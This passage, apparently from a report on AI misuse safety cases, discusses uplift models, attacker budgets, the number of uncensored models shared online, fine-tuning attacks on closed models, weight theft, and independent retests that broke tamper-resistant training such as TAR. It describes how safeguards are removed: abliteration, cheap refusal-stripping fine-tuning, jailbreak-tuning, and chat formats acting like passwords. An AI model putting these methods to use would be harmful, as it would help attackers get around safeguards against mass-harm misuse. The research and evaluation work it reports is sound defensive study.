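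Fine-tuning and red-teaming affect different parts of the calculation. *p*<sub>pre</sub> depends on how much dangerous ability the unprotected assistant has, meaning the version that the developer has trained to answer every request. If brief fine-tuning on hazardous material brings out nothing useful, *p*<sub>pre</sub> may be close to *p*<sub>none</sub>, in which case the uplift is small however easily people evade the safeguards. If fine-tuning does bring out the ability, the uplift depends on *E*.

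The uplift is a difference, so even this absolute claim depends on a baseline. *R*<sub>none</sub> is the risk if the developer doesn't release its assistant, and attackers may still have other companies' models. As those models improve, *p*<sub>none</sub> rises and the uplift from the new assistant falls, even though the world has become more dangerous. The threshold limits the risk that one assistant adds, but not the total risk.

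Both *p*<sub>none</sub> and *p*<sub>pre</sub> are hard to estimate. In the example, experts judge them with help from tests of dangerous abilities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure the difference between the two in studies that compare what people can do with a frontier model and with conventional tools.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some are false, but a developer can make all of them conservative.

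1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and simply take longer.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more.

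Some of these assumptions are easy to make cautious. For the sixth, the developer can set the daily number higher than any novice is likely to need. The second is harder, because a powerful new assistant might inspire people who would otherwise never have tried, and the experts would have to guess how many. The third matters most for open-weight models, since it assumes that no attacker will give a working method to the rest.

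### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before launch soon goes out of date, because far more people can look for jailbreaks once the assistant is public. The developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working throughout the deployment, gives its members long periods, even months, to search for jailbreaks, and lets them use anything that appears on social media or black markets. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

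Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, but they show how to check whether it is short enough. They simulated many deployments in which novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through an attempt then speed up, but they still need time to finish. With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would have acted in time.

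The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model, which seems optimistic for a method that has just become widely known. It also depends on attempts being slow. A month is far too long if an attacker could do great damage within days, and the paper leaves such threats as an open problem.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. When there are many routes to a harm, it is hard to write a set of requests that represents them all. A developer that responds to the uncertainty by making every choice as cautious as possible may keep raising false alarms. Expert judgement is also the only evidence the outline offers for several steps, including the choice of requests and the parameters of the uplift model.

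The paper covers only safeguards on a service that the developer runs. It mentions that someone might defend an open-weight model by arguing that it makes society more resilient, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws, but does not pursue the idea. In the uplift model, greater resilience would lower *D* or the chances of success and leave *E* unchanged.

### What an attacker budget has to specify

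This safety case measures nearly all of an attacker's effort as time. That is reasonable for a novice sending prompts to a website. Someone who fine-tunes a model also needs examples, computers and some knowledge of how to use them, so a safety case that relies on resistance to fine-tuning must account for these as well as time. The last column of the table shows how much of this a test with 128 examples and 16 gradient steps, like those in the tampering study, can establish.

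| Part of the budget | What the safety case must state | What the 128-example test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | How many training texts the attacker has | Resistance up to 128 |
| Gradient steps | How many updates the attacker makes | Resistance up to 16 |
| Computing | The hardware and hours available, failed runs included | The computing for each run; not how many runs an attacker can afford |
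| Money | Total spending on computing, data and paid help | Nothing directly; the computing bill for the runs is easy to work out |
| Skill | Whether the attacker can choose a method and good settings | Nothing; researchers run the attack |
| Access to data | Whether the attacker can find suitable texts and recognise them | Nothing; the testers start with the texts |
| Time before detection | How long the attacker can work before someone intervenes | Nothing |
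| Number of attackers | How many people try, and whether they share results | Nothing |

The test covers the first two rows and part of the third. The other rows describe people and circumstances, which a developer has to learn about in some other way or limit by controlling access. For example, a company that runs its own service can ban accounts, which shortens the time before detection, and can set separate limits on customers who fine-tune, but neither is possible with a downloaded model.

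Even the technical rows are hard to compare, because researchers report them in different units. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tokens, steps, compute and effort among the measures in use, and lists this variety among the unsolved problems in testing. A model that resists 1,000 fine-tuning steps on short texts may have been trained on less text than one that resists 200 steps on long texts.

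### A worked example: one success and 200 users

The number of attackers, and whether they share results, can matter more than anything else in the budget. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that 200 people a year would try to cause some large-scale harm, and that access to a model's dangerous ability adds one percentage point to each person's chance of success. If the safeguards are weak and half of these people can afford to get past them, the expected number of added successes per year is

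$$200 \times 0.50 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

Better safeguards reduce the share who can afford it to 2%:

$$200 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.04$$

That is one success every 25 years. For a closed-weight model, it would be a strong argument.

Now suppose that the weights are open and that it costs just as much to undo the model's protection, so that again only 2% can pay. The chance that at least one of the 200 can do so is

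$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

If that person posts the modified model online, the others can use it for the price of a download. All 200 then have the extra percentage point, and the expected number of successes is

$$200 \times 0.01 = 2.0$$

Allowing for the 2% chance that no attacker has the resources for the attack lowers this to about 1.96. That is roughly twice the figure for the closed model with weak safeguards, because people who could not get past even those safeguards now have access. To return to 0.04, the chance that at least one attacker has the resources would have to fall to 2%, which would require only about one attacker in 10,000 to have them, instead of one in 50.

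These numbers overstate the difference between the two cases, because users of closed-weight models can share jailbreaks. But the developer of a closed-weight model can block a shared jailbreak, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. If a universal jailbreak circulated for a month before the developer blocked it, and attempts were short and evenly spread over the year, about 17 of the 200 would benefit, which adds about 0.17 expected successes.

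The example may even understate the risk from open-weight models. It assumes that only would-be attackers try to remove the protection, but many people who do this have no interest in weapons. They enjoy the work or want a chatbot that never refuses. On the other hand, the example may overstate the risk by assuming that whoever succeeds will share the result, since someone planning an attack might well keep it secret.

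### Models that people have modified and shared

People share modified models in large numbers on Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open-weight models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models there whose makers had removed the safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of them, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression lets a model run on an ordinary computer, so the copies are often more useful to the public than the originals.

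The people who remove safeguards and the people who make copies are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that removed safeguards and 1,011 that made copies, and only 24% of the first group also made copies. Three accounts produced 52% of all the copies. Taking down an original does little because versions remain under other accounts and on other websites. Action against the few busiest copiers might do more.

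Other counts differ because researchers searched in different ways:

- Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 model pages by September 2025. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads from them.
- Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000.
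- WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face from a single method, abliteration, compared with about 600 in 2024.
- Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, put the number with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" at more than 6,500 in July 2026.

None of these figures is exact. 10a Labs relied on a single language model to sort the search results and did not measure its error rate. Keyword searches miss models with innocent names and can include models that are only described as uncensored. Download counts can exceed the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times. Sokhansanj notes that the 43.1 million downloads were comparable to the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model. But the worked example requires only one good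 copy, and these errors cannot reduce a count of thousands to zero.

The modifications generally work. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

Modifying a model has also become much easier. Abliteration finds the pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Before November 2025, this took some knowledge of how language models work, according to 10a Labs. Then a free program called Heretic reduced it to one command. The number of new original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. According to The Insider's Russian summary of a Financial Times report, Heretic's developer claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total.

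Abliteration.ai sells access to modified open-weight models through a web browser, so users don't have to download them, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company presents the service as a cybersecurity tool, and had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was published. Its customers pay for a subscription instead of supplying the skill and computing counted in an attacker budget.

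These counts show that people readily copy models that have stopped refusing. They are weaker evidence about models that lack dangerous knowledge, because someone would have to train the knowledge in and publish the result. Hobbyists have less reason to do that than to stop a chatbot from refusing.

Access to a modified model also doesn't always make a crime much more likely to succeed. In fraud tests by the AI Security Institute, uncensored open-weight models gave noticeably more help than models with safeguards, but current text-based models offered only limited practical help. For some harms, the extra percentage point in the worked example may be too high.

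### The price of thousands of steps

Casper and colleagues doubt that requiring more steps can make fine-tuning so expensive that nobody does it. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, they write, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are not sure that developers can build in enough resistance to be a real barrier to misuse.

The remark comes without a calculation, and the true cost depends on the size of the model and the length of the training texts. Still, at $50 per run, a novice with the $30,000 limit from the example safety case could pay for 600 runs, enough to try many different settings. Older figures for removing refusals are also low. Sokhansanj cites one team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and another that did the same to a Llama 2 model with 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a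 consumer graphics card.

If computing is cheap, getting the right training data may be the harder part. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is. An attacker may need only a few dozen loosely related texts to restore suppressed knowledge, as the tampering study found. But to teach a model a dangerous subject from scratch, the attacker has to collect material on it and tell good sources from bad. A novice may be unable to do this, and someone who can may need the model's help less.

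But only one person has to assemble the data if that person then shares it. 10a Labs found 178 datasets on Hugging Face that it classed as malicious and connected with removing safeguards, so people already share training data for this purpose as well as finished models. However, data for training a model to stop refusing is much easier to write than data for training it in virology.

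## Closed models that customers may fine-tune

Some developers of closed-weight models sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can then prompt that copy but never receives its weights. This service violates the absolute claim's assumption that attackers can only send prompts. Once customers can buy the same fine-tuning that the developer used as a stress test, the test no longer provides a safety margin, and a customer may buy more fine-tuning than the developer tried.

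The developer can respond by repeating the test with as much fine-tuning as the service allows and showing that the model is still harmless. Alternatively, it can show that its controls stop customers from training a dangerous model or from using one. No generally useful model in the tampering study resisted even brief fine-tuning, so a developer with a capable model will probably have to rely on controls.

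### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to customer fine-tuning in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried the service as ordinary customers, who could choose only the training data and the number of passes through it. They trained the model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then gave it 330 different requests for things that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

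Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the answers got the worst score. Training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised this to 88.8%, and training on a hundred raised it to 91.8%. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the training had mostly removed the model's refusals.

OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the hundred examples. GPT-4 gave them all the worst score, so a stricter filter was possible even then. But screening for harmful content can't fully protect the safeguards, because harmless data also weakened them. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised the share of answers with the worst score from 5.5% to 31.8%, and a similar collection called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%.

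Qi and colleagues also tried a remedy that a provider could require. Mixing 100 examples of safe behaviour into the 100 harmful ones lowered the rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

These results are for an old model, and the researchers told OpenAI about them before publication. Still, fine-tuning services that screen training data remained vulnerable to abuse in 2025, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

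Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the 2023 work, concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. This is right about refusals, since fine-tuning on ten examples removed them from both kinds of model. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because a provider can shut down a customer's fine-tuned model but not one that has been downloaded.

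### Measuring the damage from harmless data

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own business may make it less safe without knowing it. Two studies from Canada's National Research Council tried to measure this effect, and both found that the result depended heavily on how they measured it.

Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. They made five passes through the data, saved the model after each pass, and repeated every run five times with different random seeds. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and measured the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

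Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every case, but chance affected the size of the increase. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Meta model fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A developer that trains and tests once could report either figure.

The researchers also trained the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from unfamiliar content or formatting in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

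In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They used four low-rank settings and five passes for each combination, which gave 400 fine-tuned versions. On the four datasets with checkable answers, they picked each model's most accurate version, since a real customer would probably use that one. They then asked the chosen versions 1,840 harmful questions and had Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier, judge the answers. The table shows the percentage it judged harmful.

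| Model | Before | After school maths (GSM8k) | After science with reasoning (Science10k) | After multiple-choice science (ARC) | After yes/no questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

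The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Most of the rises are small. The two large ones, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably measurement errors. Fine-tuning on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the models began to answer the safety questions that way too. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe, although a letter on its own can't help anyone commit a crime.

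The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety also depends on the test questions. After training on school maths, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful questions.

The definition of safety also affects the result. When the smallest model was trained on Alpaca, its rate of harmful answers often fell between the first pass and the fifth, while its rate of compliance rose. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Fraser and colleagues counted compliance and found that further training kept safety low or made it worse, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted harmful answers and found that safety usually recovered in later passes.

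They also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a low-rank update after training to preserve the effect of the original safety training. On school maths, it cut the larger Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the larger Qwen model had a harmful answer rate of 9.7%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary version. A provider therefore can't assume that a method that protects one model will protect another.

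Developers who cite a result of this kind in a safety case should choose the questions, the judge and the number of repeated runs before testing, and confirm that the fine-tuned model still writes coherent answers. They also need to test separately for dangerous knowledge, because these benchmarks mostly measure whether a model complies with requests.

### What a provider would have to state and check

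The provider of a fine-tuning service partly controls the attacker budget, because it decides what to sell and to whom. The safety case can state those decisions as assumptions.

| Assumption | What the provider states | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may fine-tune | Which customers qualify and how it verifies them | Whether testers can get in with a false identity or return after a ban |
| How much | The most examples, passes and training jobs per customer, and the methods on offer | How dangerous the model becomes after that much fine-tuning |
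| Which models | Every model on offer, including old ones | What each model can do once it has stopped refusing |
| Tests before use | The tests, the pass marks and the response to a failure | How often the tests miss a model that a red team has made harmful |
| How access ends | What triggers a ban, how long it takes and what happens to the customer's models | Whether a trial ban reaches every copy in time |

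The checks on quantity have to cover repeated attempts. If a customer can keep submitting jobs until a model passes, even a test with a low error rate will eventually let a bad one through.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft offer at the end of 2026

In early 2024, Stanford HAI listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered customer fine-tuning or planned to. OpenAI is now winding its service down. In May 2026 it closed the service to customers who had never fine-tuned before, and in July to those who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027.

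Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Foundry. In May 2026, the newest model listed in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* was GPT-5, released in August 2025, which selected customers could fine-tune in a private preview. By the end of that month, Microsoft had moved GPT-5 fine-tuning to what it called "gated" general availability. GPT-5 is the strongest closed model listed in these documents as open to customer fine-tuning, and by the end of 2026 it is more than a year old.

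Customers can train GPT-5 only by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The tampering study trained models on passages of text, so its results provide little evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning.

A safety case for OpenAI's service would not cover Microsoft's, even for the same model. The two companies run separate checks, and according to Microsoft's *Model retirements*, fine-tuned models on Foundry have their own retirement schedule.

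OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten training examples. Microsoft sets the same minimum and tells customers that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's answers. Ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals, though Microsoft's statement may be true of ordinary business tasks. Microsoft's upper limit is a 512-megabyte file. At about four characters per token, this is more than 100 million tokens, a few thousand times the text in the 64-passage attack. A few-shot test alone could not support a safety case for a service with that limit.

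**Tests before use.** After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft screens the training data automatically, then simulates conversations with the finished model to look for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. None of these categories is specifically about biological weapons, so a provider worried about them would have to add a test of the fine-tuned model's knowledge of them.

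Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI's controls have an effect. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through the service and found that, unlike their open-weight models, it became safer on average than the original. OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating the model before letting them use it, according to the log. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the benchmark. But a version trained on Dolly produced violent threats that the researchers had not seen from the original, so a better average did not rule out new kinds of bad answers.

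Strict screening can also turn away honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected a training file as unsafe although its public moderation tool flagged nothing in it. One unverified complaint is weak evidence of how often this happens. A provider that loosens its filter in response to such complaints would have to repeat the checks in its safety case.

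*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a more thorough inspection, in which an AI agent examines the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and rates the job's risk. Because the agent compares the two versions of the model, it could notice a change that a data filter would miss.

**Ending access.** According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 receives errors and a warning by email. If it keeps sending them, usually for seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also block a single end user of a customer's product, but only if the customer attaches an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI recommends this but doesn't require it.

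A week is shorter than the two weeks that the example misuse safety case assumes a novice needs. But these rules are for GPT-5, and a provider relying on them for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have to show that the same monitoring applies. Closing one subscription may also leave a working model in another, because Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of their models between subscriptions.

### If someone steals the weights

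All these controls depend on the provider being the only one with the weights. If someone steals and publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, and passing a few-shot test is no longer enough for the safety case.

A safety case can include this possibility as a probability. If *q* is the chance that the weights leak within a year, the expected harm is

$$R = (1 - q)\,R_{\text{closed}} + q\,R_{\text{stolen}}$$

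In the earlier invented example with 200 would-be attackers, the well-protected closed model led to 0.04 added successes a year and the open one to about 1.96. With a 2% chance of a leak, the expected total for the closed model is about 0.08, and theft accounts for half of it. This assumes the leak happens at the start of the year and everyone gets the weights. A thief who kept them private might do less harm, although someone able to steal the weights may also be better than a novice at using the model. At 2% a year, the chance of a leak grows to nearly 6% over three years.

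To defend a low value of *q*, the developer needs evidence about its security:

- A list of every copy of the weights and of the people and programs that can read them. If a partner hosts the model, its copies and staff belong on the list.
- Results from testers who tried to steal the weights, some starting from outside the company and some with an employee's access.
- Limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a strict limit could make copying it slow enough to notice.
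- An estimate of how quickly the developer would discover a theft, based on drills.

The developer also has to state which thieves the safety case covers. It may have good evidence that it can keep out ordinary criminals but very little that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service. For the thieves it can't rule out, the developer has to estimate *R*<sub>stolen</sub> directly, by fine-tuning the model as heavily as those thieves could and measuring what it can then do.

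## Tamper-resistant training under independent retesting

Ordinary models easily fail the fine-tuning test, so researchers have tried training models to pass it and have published dozens of such defences in the past few years. A completely successful defence would support the absolute claim even for an open-weight model, and would make stolen weights much less dangerous.

The best-documented attempt at tamper-resistant training is TAR, which came closest to passing in the tampering study. Its developers reported how many gradient steps it resisted and published the protected models, so other researchers could test the claim.

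### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change the weights freely but can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps. It excludes attackers who could pay a large part of the original training cost, because they could train a model without safeguards.

The developer first suppresses the hazardous knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random patterns. This first stage does not have to withstand fine-tuning. The second stage repeats the following steps 750 times:

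1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, test the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text. Work out which change to the parameters would make its predictions less informative.
3. Apply that change to the original model instead of the copy.
4. In the same update, train the original on ordinary text so that it keeps its general ability.

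In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *a* is an attack drawn from a set *A*, and *a*(θ) is the model's parameters after the attack. L<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous ability, and L<sub>retain</sub> is low if the unattacked model is still good at everything else. The two λs weight these losses. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave L<sub>TR</sub> a weight of 4 and L<sub>retain</sub> a weight of 1.

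The term that preserves general ability has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{start}}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

L<sub>LM</sub> is the usual prediction loss on an ordinary text *x*. The other part penalises any change in the model's internal activity *h* on that text since the start of the second stage.

Step 3 is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to trace each parameter's effect through all 64 updates of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. The training program instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, *a*(θ) = θ + Δ, on the assumption that a change that helps at the shifted point also helps at the original one.

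The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> strongly affected how long the defence held. An earlier method by other researchers maximised the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. They switched to maximising entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the model gives every possible token the same probability. With this objective, the defence eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

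### From 5,000 steps to 500

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using models released by the methods' developers. They report that the first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and described tests with 28 attackers.

The researchers first repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks on TAR with the original code. They ran each one five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the retest, the best of each attack's five runs exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so the same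 attack could produce the published result with one seed and succeed with another.

RepNoise had a similar problem. Its developers had switched off the shuffling of training examples, so their tests had no randomness. With shuffling on, the most successful of five attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

Other small changes had large effects too:

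- **Training software.** Attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the developers' own programs.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** A modest change to how the learning rate varied over the attack turned an unreliable attack on TAR into one that nearly always worked.
- **Prompt format.** The first released TAR model scored close to 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and graded its written answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

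The last result also matters for closed-weight models. Fabien Roger worried that a model might resist fine-tuning and still reveal its knowledge to someone with the right password. The first TAR model had resisted most of its developers' attacks, but the chat format worked rather like a password. A tester might have noticed this by also questioning the fine-tuned models in chat format, which is a reason to vary the questions as well as the training.

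Tamirisa and colleagues traced two of these failures to mistakes. The conversations they used to preserve general ability contained a good deal of the material they were trying to suppress, which explains the weakness in chat format. They cleaned the data and trained a new model without this weakness, although Qi and colleagues found that it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. The other mistake was in the data-loading software, which did not apply the seeds they had chosen. As a result, they had tested TAR only on data orderings already used in training.

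After these corrections, the paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Its final tests in biology use 26 attackers, each running for 500 steps by default. The attacker's loss stays high for about 500 steps regardless of the seed, then varies from run to run.

### An average of 35%, a worst case of 68%

In those final tests, the TAR model scored 28.1% on WMDP-Bio before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them. Four other unlearning methods averaged between 61.3% and 66.0% after the same attacks. TAR lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%, while the other methods lowered it by only a couple of points.

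Eighteen of the 26 attacks left TAR's score at 30% or lower, but six raised it above 50%, and the most successful raised it to 68%, compared with 70.5% for a model with no defence. An attacker can try all 26 and keep the best result, so the relevant post-attack score for a safety case is 68%. The 35% average mostly reflects how many weak attacks the developers happened to include.

Qi and colleagues made the same objection to the first version. Twenty of its 28 attackers used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which largely broke the defence.

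Qi and colleagues also looked into why TAR stops some attacks. In the attacks that failed, the gradients were enormous for the first few steps, and the resulting updates seem to have damaged the model. TAR's protection may therefore depend on the attacker's training being unstable at the start. When they designed an attack with steadier early training, it recovered most of the knowledge every time.

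The hazardous knowledge was still in the model after tamper-resistant training. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the biology texts its developers wanted it to retain also restored most of its score on the hazardous questions. A RepNoise model regained much of its ability to answer harmful questions after training on just 100 harmless examples.

This instability can also affect honest customers. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts and raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, with little change in its score on hazardous biology. But when the defence stops an attack, the model's general ability also collapses, so a company whose training data happened to include some of the suppressed material could end up with a broken model.

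### Testing many defences in the same way

Two failures could be due to chance. TamperBench, the 2026 comparison of nine attacks on 21 models, is a broader test, though it tests refusal rather than dangerous knowledge. Five of its 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with a defence built in. TAR had the lowest worst-case harmfulness of the five, 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model, but it also caused the large loss of general ability already described. CRL, a defence that extends representation rerouting, reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

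Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models and measured average harmfulness after deliberate attacks. TAR again did slightly better than most, but only on one model, where average harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79. On two of the models, four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left harmfulness within 0.04 of its level with no defence. The other two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10 and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

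The researchers ran these defences at their published settings but attacked them at the best settings a search could find, which may have put the defences at a disadvantage. They therefore also searched for better settings for two of the defences, using a much weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. This helped against the weak attack, with Booster reducing one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. These methods may protect a company that trains on slightly contaminated data, but they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

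The most harmful attack also varied from model to model. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular kind of prompt, did the most damage to 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that method would have underestimated the risk from the other seven.

### Scoring the whole attack

Most of these tests compare a model before and after an attack. That can miss an important difference, because a model that holds out for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that gives way after 50, even if both end up with the same score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that covers the whole course of fine-tuning:

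$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and *T* is the length of the attack in steps. *S*(*t*) is the model's safety at step *t*, measured as the share of WMDP-Bio questions it gets wrong, and *C*(*t*) is its average score on three tests of general ability. Because the two are multiplied, a model scores well only if it is safe and useful at the same time.

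The table shows the product for three invented models over 500 steps, measured every 100 steps. All three start with a WMDP-Bio score of 25% and a general score of 60%, so the product starts at 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. If the biology score rises to 65%, the product falls to 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21. If the biology score stays at 25% but the general score falls to 15%, the product is about 0.11. The last column is the area under the curve divided by 500.

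| Invented model | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regains the knowledge after step 400 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Regains it by step 100 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Loses its general ability by step 100 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The first two models look identical at the end of the attack, but the first scores nearly twice as high as the second. The third never regains its hazardous knowledge, yet it scores lowest because the attack has made it useless.

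TAR scored lowest of the eleven models Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, whether its score was 0.145, as in their table, or 0.161, as in their text. It got only about 8% of the biology questions right on average. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. A Llama model with a different defence, latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, and a slightly newer Llama model with no defence scored 0.316, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions per test.

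The measure suits comparisons better than safety cases. A small Microsoft model with no special defence got the top score, 0.358. A model can score well by knowing little biology to begin with, which may be a good reason to prefer it but doesn't show how well a defence works. More importantly, the score is an average over time, and an attacker can stop at whichever step gives the most dangerous model, so a safety case also needs the worst result at any step.

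### Why resistance wears away

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, offer a general explanation for these failures. The developer has to settle on a defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Every defence they examined, 15 in all, relies on a limited picture of the attacker, and nothing enforces the protection once someone else has the weights. They sort the training objectives into four types:

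| What the developer trains for | What the protection covers |
|---|---|
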